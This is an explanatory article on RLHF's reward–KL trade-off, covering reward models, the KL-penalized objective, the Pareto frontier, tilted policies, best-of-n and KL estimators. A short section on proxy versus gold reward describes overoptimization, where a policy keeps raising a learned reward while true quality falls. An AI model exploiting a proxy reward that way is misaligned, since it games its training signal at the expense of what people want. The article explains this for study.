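# Reward and KL Divergence in RLHF: Reading the Pareto Frontier Between Reward Gained and Drift from the Reference Model

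## What are reward, reference model and KL divergence in preference fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses people prefer. People compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score, called the reward. Further training pushes the language model toward responses with high rewards, but also moves it away from the starting model. Researchers usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Plotting saved versions of the model by reward and KL shows how much reward each has gained and how far it has drifted, and the points with the best trade-offs between the two form a Pareto frontier.

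A model has to drift from the reference model to gain reward, but a large drift is suspect because the reward comes from an imperfect model of human judgement. That reward model's scores are least reliable for text unlike its training data.

### From preferences to a policy

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model.

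The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs in which one response ranks above the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes practical advantages of comparisons over written answers. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

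A reward model turns these pairs into a score $r(x,y)$ for any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it gives the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

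Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the pairs, where $P$ is the probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

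The last step is policy optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores the complete response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

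### The objective and its penalty

The algorithm does not maximise reward alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model from which researchers measure the policy's drift. It is usually the SFT model that training started from, though Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can also be used. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

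Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for penalizing KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) add a reason specific to their tasks. They asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, such as how happy it sounded, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference model defined part of the task.

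The penalty's weight varies widely in practice. Ziegler's group used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used 0.001. Their KL typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1 units of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 moves a preference only from 50% to 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. Including a KL term in the objective therefore doesn't show that it did much to restrain the policy.

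Direct methods pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy that maximises the objective determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore writes the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to people's choices.

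### KL divergence by hand

For one prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is over every possible complete response, and the value for a checkpoint (the saved weights of a policy at one point in training) is the average over prompts. Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, and training has moved probability from the first to the third.

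| Response | Reference model | Policy | log(policy / reference) | Policy × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.916 | +0.458 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | **0.275** |

The KL is about 0.27 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, the unit for base 2, so the KL is also about 0.40 bits. Responses drawn from this policy are typically $e^{0.27}$, or about 1.3, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Ziegler's group trained their sentiment policy to a target KL of 10 nats, where the typical ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

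Individual terms can be negative, as the row for A shows, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL also depends on direction. If the policy always gave response C, its KL from the reference model would be $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats. The KL in the opposite direction would be infinite, because the reference model assigns half its probability to A, which that policy never produces. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. The RLHF objective uses the first direction, which heavily penalizes a policy that often gives responses the reference model would almost never give.

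The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. RLHF software often uses this fact to apply the KL penalty token by token, and usually adds the reward at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A KL averaged per token is much smaller than the KL of the whole response, so the two should not be plotted on the same axis. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate KL from samples, which introduces error.

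### Reward has no natural zero and no fixed unit

The table doesn't show whether the shift toward C was an improvement. Judging that requires a score for each response. If A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 3, the reference model averages 1.7 and the policy averages 2.3.

Neither figure is meaningful on its own, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons can't determine where the reward model's zero should be, and researchers choose it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' written answers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. For a plot against KL, it is convenient to subtract the reference model's average reward, which puts the reference model at 0 and turns every other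 figure into a gain, such as 0.6 for the toy policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove in the DPO paper that the shift can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy, so two checkpoints' average rewards are comparable only over the same prompts.

The unit of reward is nearly as arbitrary as its zero. A response that scores 1 higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time, but only if the reward model's confidence matches how often people agree with it. This interpretation does not apply to rewards that do not come from comparisons. Two reward models could also rank every response the same way while one gives scores ten times as spread out. Researchers therefore often divide the reward by its standard deviation over the reference model's responses. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference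 model. In the toy case, the standard deviation is 0.78, and the policy's gain becomes 0.77 standard deviations.

Rescaling the reward also changes the effect of a given β. On the original scores, the toy policy gains 0.6 in reward, and a β of 0.1 subtracts a KL penalty of only 0.03. A β of 3 raises the penalty to 0.82, which exceeds the gain, so the policy does worse on the objective than the reference model. If all the scores were ten times larger, β would have to be ten times larger to favour the same policy. A β copied from a paper that used a different reward model may therefore be far too strong or too weak.

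### The reward–KL plot

The plot has KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical. If rewards are centred so that the reference model's average is zero, the reference model is at the origin, because its KL from itself is also zero. Each checkpoint adds one point. Some plots use the square root of KL on the horizontal axis, which changes the shape of the curves but not which points are better. Ziegler and colleagues drew an early example for a small model with a sentiment reward. Policies further from the reference model earned more reward but produced less natural text.

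The toy policy has a KL of 0.27 and a reward of 0.77. A policy that always gives response C has a higher reward, 1.66, but a much higher KL, 1.61. A policy that always gives B is worse than the toy policy on both measures. Its reward is 0.38, about half as much, and its KL is 1.20, more than four times as much.

A checkpoint is *dominated* when another has at least as much reward and at most as much KL, and is strictly better on one of the two. A checkpoint is *Pareto optimal* when no other checkpoint dominates it. The policy that always gives B is dominated. The other two are Pareto optimal, and so is the reference model, because nothing else has zero KL. The Pareto optimal points form the measured frontier. This frontier depends on which checkpoints were saved, and a new checkpoint can remove an old one from it by dominating it. The ideal frontier is the best reward that any policy could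 reach at each KL, and we can derive its shape mathematically.

Dominance rests on a judgement that lower KL is better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) similarly describes KL as "a resource to be spent". But users of a language model never see its KL, and drift matters to them only to the extent that it comes with something they would mind.

### Proxy and gold reward

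The vertical axis can show either proxy reward or gold reward. The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model that training optimises. The gold reward stands for what people really want. Strictly, only human judgement can supply it, which is slow and expensive for a whole training run. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then score every checkpoint on both rewards. A policy can keep gaining proxy reward while its gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. An axis labelled only "reward" nearly always shows the proxy, and a checkpoint that is Pareto optimal on the proxy may be dominated on the gold reward.

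### What people use the plot for

A developer can use the frontier to choose a checkpoint. After deciding how much drift to accept, they can take the checkpoint with the highest reward within that limit and discard the dominated ones.

Plotting performance against KL also helps in choosing β. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related methods at seven values of β, then plotted how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to the ones in the dataset against KL. Each β led to a different KL, and the plot showed which values let the model drift too far from the reference model. But β does not determine KL exactly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare, so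 in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a KL target.

The most ambitious use of the frontier is to compare methods. Rafailov et al. did this in the original DPO paper because slightly more reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily desirable. They made 22 training runs across several methods on a task of writing positive film reviews, and evaluated the policy every 100 training steps. They reported that DPO had by far the most efficient frontier, ahead even of a version of PPO trained on the true reward. They could draw this frontier only because a sentiment classifier defined the true reward for the task. They had no such function for summarisation and dialogue, so they compared methods there by win rate.

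## How much reward can a given amount of KL buy?

The ideal frontier is the best reward any policy could reach at each KL. It depends only on how the reference model's responses score, so a better training algorithm can't raise it. The mathematics assumes the reward is known exactly, and it is the same for a proxy reward as for the gold reward.

### The exponentially tilted policy

The policy that maximises reward minus β times KL has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

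$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the exponentially tilted policy. The same formula is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

The toy policy has this form. With a β of 1.09, each point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 2.5. For rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of 1.25, 1.875 and 3.125. Dividing these by their sum, 6.25, gives the toy policy's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The toy policy averages a reward of 2.3 at a KL of 0.27 nats, and no policy with that KL or less can average more.

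The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective of any policy π, on a single prompt, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the last KL is zero only when π is the tilted policy. The tilted policy is therefore the only one that maximizes the objective, and every other policy falls short by β times its KL from the tilted policy, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows. In the toy case, the objective's maximum is 2.0 and the reference model reaches 1.7, a shortfall of 0.3.

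The tilted policy also has to lie on the ideal frontier, because no policy scores higher on the objective, and one with more reward and no more KL would. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that the best policy at each KL is unique, and that a policy with nearly the best reward must be close to it. If a policy's KL from the reference is no larger than the tilted policy's, and its reward is within ε of the best, then its KL from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. A policy that averaged 2.25 in the toy case, rather than 2.3, would be within 0.046 nats of the tilted policy. Even so, two distributions 0.046 nats apart can place up to 15% of their probability on different responses.

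### The slope of the frontier is β

Lowering β from a very large value toward zero moves the tilted policy along the whole frontier. The formulas are simpler in terms of $\lambda = 1/\beta$, which grows as the penalty weakens, and the function

$$\Lambda(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]$$

The average here is over the reference model's responses, so Λ is just $\log Z$ written as a function of λ. Its derivative is the average of $r$ with each response weighted by $e^{\lambda r}$, which is the average reward of the tilted policy. The log ratio of the tilted policy to the reference model is $\lambda r - \Lambda(\lambda)$ for each response, and averaging it over the tilted policy gives the KL:

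$$\text{reward} = \Lambda'(\lambda), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \lambda \Lambda'(\lambda) - \Lambda(\lambda)$$

When λ increases slightly, reward rises at the rate $\Lambda''(\lambda)$ and KL rises at the rate $\lambda\Lambda''(\lambda)$. The slope of the frontier is the first rate divided by the second, which is $1/\lambda$, or β. For a small move along the frontier, β is therefore the reward gained per nat of KL. Reaching a higher KL requires a smaller β, so the frontier is concave and each further nat adds less reward than the one before.

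| β | Average reward | KL (nats) | Extra reward per nat since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.70 | 0 | |
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| 1.09 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 0.34 |

The frontier is steepest at the reference model, where its slope is infinite. Very close to that point, the gain in reward is approximately the reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the first 0.01 nats of KL can raise reward by about 0.14 standard deviations. We should therefore expect a large early gain for very little KL with almost any reward.

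### A Gaussian reward and a pass/fail reward

Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then $\Lambda(\lambda) = \lambda\mu + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. The tilted policy's average reward is $\mu + \lambda\sigma^2$ and its KL is $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating λ gives

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

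Two nats of KL allow a gain of 2σ, and eight nats allow 4σ, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. This frontier is a straight line when plotted against the square root of KL, which is why some researchers prefer that axis. Rewards in real training runs often grow roughly this way at first.

In the Gaussian case, the optimal policy for a given β has a KL of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ from the reference model. With σ equal to 1, a β of 0.1 gives 50 nats, and Anthropic's β of 0.001 would give 500,000. No real reward stays Gaussian that far out, but runs that stayed below 100 nats had probably stopped well short of the optimum. A run's β equals the slope of the frontier at its final checkpoint only if training has reached the optimum.

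When a plot averages over many prompts, the best policy uses one β for all of them, so its KL is higher on prompts where responses differ more in reward. If σ is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the KL is nine times as large on the second. The averaged frontier keeps the same formula, with σ equal to the root mean square of the per-prompt values, here 2.24. The standard deviation over all responses pooled can be larger because it includes differences between prompts, which no policy can exploit. If the average rewards on these two prompts differed by 4, the pooled standard deviation would be 3, and using it would make the calculated ceiling a third too high.

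Some rewards take only two values, for example when a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Suppose a response earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the reference model passes with probability $p$. Tilting then raises the total probability of the passing responses without changing their relative probabilities. For a policy that passes with probability $q$, the lowest possible KL is

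$$\mathrm{KL} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.25$, raising the pass rate to 50% takes 0.14 nats. Going from 50% to 75% takes another 0.41, and going from 75% to 100% takes another 0.84. The frontier ends there, at a KL of $\log(1/p)$, or 1.39 nats. The policy at that endpoint is equivalent to sampling from the reference model until a response passes, which takes four attempts on average. Further drift adds no reward, so the endpoint policy dominates any policy with a larger KL, such as one that always passes but favours one style of correct answer over another.

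### A bound that no policy can exceed

Real reward distributions rarely match either case exactly, but the Gaussian formula survives as an upper limit for a large class of rewards. The identity used to prove that the tilted policy is optimal implies, for any policy and any positive number $t$,

$$t \cdot \text{gain} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big]$$

where μ is the reference model's average reward and the gain is the policy's improvement over it. This is the entropy inequality. Now suppose that the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Dividing by $t$ gives

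$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument in a model with Gaussian rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound for rewards in general under the same condition.

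The condition holds, roughly, when very high scores are no more common among the reference model's responses than under a Gaussian distribution. Such rewards are called sub-Gaussian. The σ in the condition can be larger than the ordinary standard deviation, as it must be in the toy example. The standard deviation there is 0.78, which would limit the gain to 0.58 at a KL of 0.27, but the toy policy gains 0.60. The rewards are skewed by one rare, high-scoring response, so 0.78 is too small to satisfy the condition. For a reward with a minimum and a maximum, half the range is always large enough, which gives a σ of 1 here and a limit of 0.74.

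Heavier-tailed rewards raise the limit. Mroueh shows that for "sub-gamma" rewards, whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential, the limit has an extra term proportional to KL. This term dominates at high KL, where reward could then grow almost linearly with KL. He concludes that a better algorithm can't exceed the square-root limit, but a reference model with heavier-tailed rewards could raise it. Heavy tails help only if the highest-scoring outputs are actually good, since errors in a proxy reward can also have heavy tails.

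### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It requires no training, and its KL has a formula. Suppose that no two responses tie and that each is individually very improbable. Let $Q$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. That response wins only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by $nQ^{n-1}$. The log ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log Q$. For the winning response, $Q$ behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages $-1/n$. The KL is therefore

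$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The win rate of best-of-n, meaning the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference model, is $n/(n+1)$. The n + 1 responses are independent draws from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the fresh one is best with probability $1/(n+1)$.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate | Gain for a Gaussian reward | Bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ |
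|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56σ | 0.62σ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |

For a Gaussian reward, the bound is also the ideal frontier, so best-of-n achieves between 91% and 93% of the possible gain in these cases. Best-of-4 uses 0.64 nats of KL for a gain the tilted policy could reach with 0.53.

Best-of-n does even better when measured by win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the highest win rate possible at each KL. Maximising win rate means using $Q$ as the reward, so the optimal policy tilts the reference model by $e^{cQ}$ for some constant $c$. Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n is always within one percentage point of this optimum. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the optimum wins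 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. This frontier is the same for every model and prompt because $Q$ has the same distribution for any reward without ties.

Other ways of selecting samples have lower win rates than best-of-n at the same KL. One alternative is to keep sampling until a response exceeds a fixed score. For a pass/fail reward, this gives the endpoint of the ideal frontier. But at a KL of 0.64, its win rate is 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4, because it boosts all responses above the threshold equally, however good they are.

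Best-of-n is also limited in practice because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. Trained policies can reach a much larger KL than is practical with best-of-n.

### When the KL formula is too high

For years researchers used $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, the reference model produces either a good response or a bad one, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n samples are bad, which happens with probability $1/2^n$. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the good response, and its KL approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula keeps rising with n and gives 1.84 nats at n =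 16. The win rate against the reference model approaches 0.75 instead of 1, because the reference model also gives the good response half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

The formula fails here because the samples repeat. Once the best response is in the set, drawing more samples changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far off even at n ≈ 20.

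Ties in reward, like repeated responses, make the formula overstate the KL, even when the responses are all different. Under a pass/fail reward with a pass rate of 25%, best-of-4 passes 68% of the time. Its true KL is 0.41 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. If ties are broken at random, best-of-n preserves the relative probabilities among passing responses and among failing ones, so it is exactly a tilted policy and lies on the ideal frontier. A plot based on the formula would place it too far to the right, making it look inefficient and any trained policy on the same plot look better by comparison than it should.

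### Where best-of-n falls short

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so it does badly when the gaps between their rewards are very uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.42 nats and gains 0.15 in reward, about two thirds of the 0.23 that the tilted policy gains at the same KL. Half of the responses it selects are the middle one, which is hardly better than the worst. The tilted policy uses the size of the rewards and moves more probability to the best response. In this example, best-of-n does not get close to the frontier until n is about 50.

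Soft best-of-n corrects this by choosing among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As n grows, its distribution approaches the tilted policy for that β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible for this method in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, this KL is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)/n$. At β = 0.5, 16 samples guarantee a KL below 0.09 nats, but at β = 0.1, guaranteeing 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples. The method can therefore follow the frontier closely where β is moderate, but near the high-reward end the guarantee requires too many samples to be useful. A more recent variant, *ExpBoN* (2026), approaches the tilted policy's reward and KL exponentially fast in n.

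Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for rewards without ties, plain best-of-n matches the tilted policy exactly only if the reward has a maximum and the probability of scoring below a given level falls exponentially with the distance from that maximum. Yang and colleagues proved that the two policies become equivalent as responses grow longer, if tokens are independent and their rewards add up. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to tokens that depend on the preceding context. But n has to grow exponentially with length, and the policies converge only in KL per token. These theorems help explain why best-of-n works well, but they don't guarantee that best-of-16 will be near the frontier for a particular reward model.

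### Using the ideal frontier as a ceiling

The formula for the frontier depends only on the rewards of the reference model's responses, so a developer can estimate the frontier before training anything. They sample the reference model's responses to each prompt, score them, and average $e^{\lambda r}$ for a range of λ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a few thousand samples from the base model were enough for a reliable estimate of the full frontier in its experiments. Best-of-n was on or near this frontier at every KL tested. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, were always well below it, so at least for those rewards, the trained policies could have earned much more reward at the same KL.

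The estimate is less trustworthy at high KL. At a KL of 5 nats, the tilted policy's responses are typically about 150 times as probable under it as under the reference model, so a sample from the reference model contains few of them. Reweighting N sampled responses to a prompt can never produce a KL above $\log N$, which is 8.5 nats for 5,000 samples. Beyond that point the estimated frontier is flat even if the true one is still rising, so a checkpoint could appear to beat the frontier only because the estimate is too low.

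Within the reliable range, the ceiling shows how close a checkpoint's reward gain is to the best possible at its KL. Suppose a checkpoint has gained 2σ at a KL of 8 nats, and the reward is roughly Gaussian under the reference model. The best possible gain at that KL is 4σ, twice what the checkpoint achieved. A 2σ gain was possible at 2 nats, so the other 6 came from changes that the gain did not require. If the reward is a proxy, this comparison applies only to the proxy score. The gold reward has a further limit, which Aouad and colleagues attribute to the amount of preference data.

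A checkpoint above the ceiling suggests a problem with the measurements or with the ceiling's assumptions. The KL estimate may be too low, or σ may come from different prompts. The reward may also have a heavier tail than the ceiling assumes, as in the toy example, where the ordinary standard deviation put the ceiling below the gain the policy actually achieved.

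## How is a checkpoint's KL measured, and how can the number mislead?

Comparing a checkpoint with the ideal frontier requires its KL, which nobody can compute exactly for a real language model because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of exactly 200 tokens. Developers can, however, compute the exact probability that each model gives to a particular response, and each model's full distribution over the next token after a given prefix (the prompt and the response so far).

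An estimator approximates the KL using responses sampled from the policy and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. It is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true KL. A single estimate from an unbiased estimator can still be far from the true KL if the estimator's variance is high.

### Three estimators on one response

Suppose the policy completes the prompt "The film was" with two words. The first is "very" or "not", and the second is "good" or "bad".

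| Next word | Policy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| "very" as the first word | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "good" after "very" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "good" after "not" | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Say the policy produces "very good". The probability of this response is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 under the policy and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under the reference model. The plain estimator is the log ratio of the two, averaged over samples:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

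Here the k1 estimator gives log(0.72/0.30), or 0.88 nats. Its name comes from Schulman's 2020 note, *Approximating KL Divergence*. The estimator is unbiased but noisy, because the log ratio is negative for many responses even though the KL itself is never negative.

Schulman's k3 adds a correction to k1. If $r$ is the reference model's probability for the response divided by the policy's, then

$$k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

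The last part, $-\log r$, is k1. The correction $r - 1$ averages zero over the policy's samples, because weighting $r$ by the policy's probabilities gives the reference model's probabilities, which sum to 1. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. The correction can reduce the noise because $r$ is large when k1 is low, so the two partly offset each other. It also keeps k3 from being negative, since $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$. For "very good", $r$ is 0.42 and k3 is 0.29.

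Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, apply an older statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. Their estimator keeps the sampled prefixes, but replaces each sampled token's log ratio with the average over every token the policy could have chosen at that point:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

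The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and is the exact next-token KL at that prefix. It is 0.193 for the first word and 0.226 for the word after "very", so the estimate for "very good" is 0.42.

| Sampled response | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k3 | Rao–Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| not bad | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| very bad | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
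| not good | 0.04 | 0.25 | −1.83 | 3.42 | 0.39 |
| Average over the policy | | | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

All three estimators average 0.41, the true KL. The Rao–Blackwellized one hardly varies, because the only randomness left is whether the first word is "very" or "not". Real responses have hundreds of tokens and far more varied prefixes, so the improvement is smaller. The method needs both models' full next-token distributions instead of one probability per token. Amini and colleagues find that the running time grows at the same rate as for k1, because the models compute these distributions anyway. The example code in Lambert's textbook does the full-vocabulary calculation in a single library call.

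### Why k3 fails at large KL

Schulman tested k3 on pairs of Gaussian distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, and that of k3 was only 1.4 times. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 and 1.7, so k3 had lost most of its advantage. If we extend the same example to larger shifts, k3 becomes noisier than k1 above about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats its standard deviation is 7.0 nats, compared with 2.0 for k1. Checkpoints on a reward–KL plot are often well above 2 nats.

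Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on real language models. Their reference model was a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, and they used DPO to train a policy to write positive ones. They took the first few tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. They then computed every estimator repeatedly from small groups of those responses.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 per prompt | 10 per prompt |
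|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best weight on the correction | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, k3 was 16 times as noisy as k1. At a KL of 6.76 nats, a typical response is about 860 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Its $r$ is therefore about 0.001, and its k3 is almost exactly its k1 minus 1. Since $r$ has to average 1, a few rare responses must have an enormous $r$. Amini and colleagues found that these were often negative reviews, which were quite probable under the reference model. Similarly, the policy in the toy example produces "not good" only 4% of the time, but that response accounts for a third of k3's average.

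k3 is unbiased in theory, but its estimate here was 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing $r$. Missing the rarest responses would also lower the estimate, by up to 1 nat. Using the best weight for the correction, instead of Schulman's weight of 1, removed the failure but did not improve on k1.
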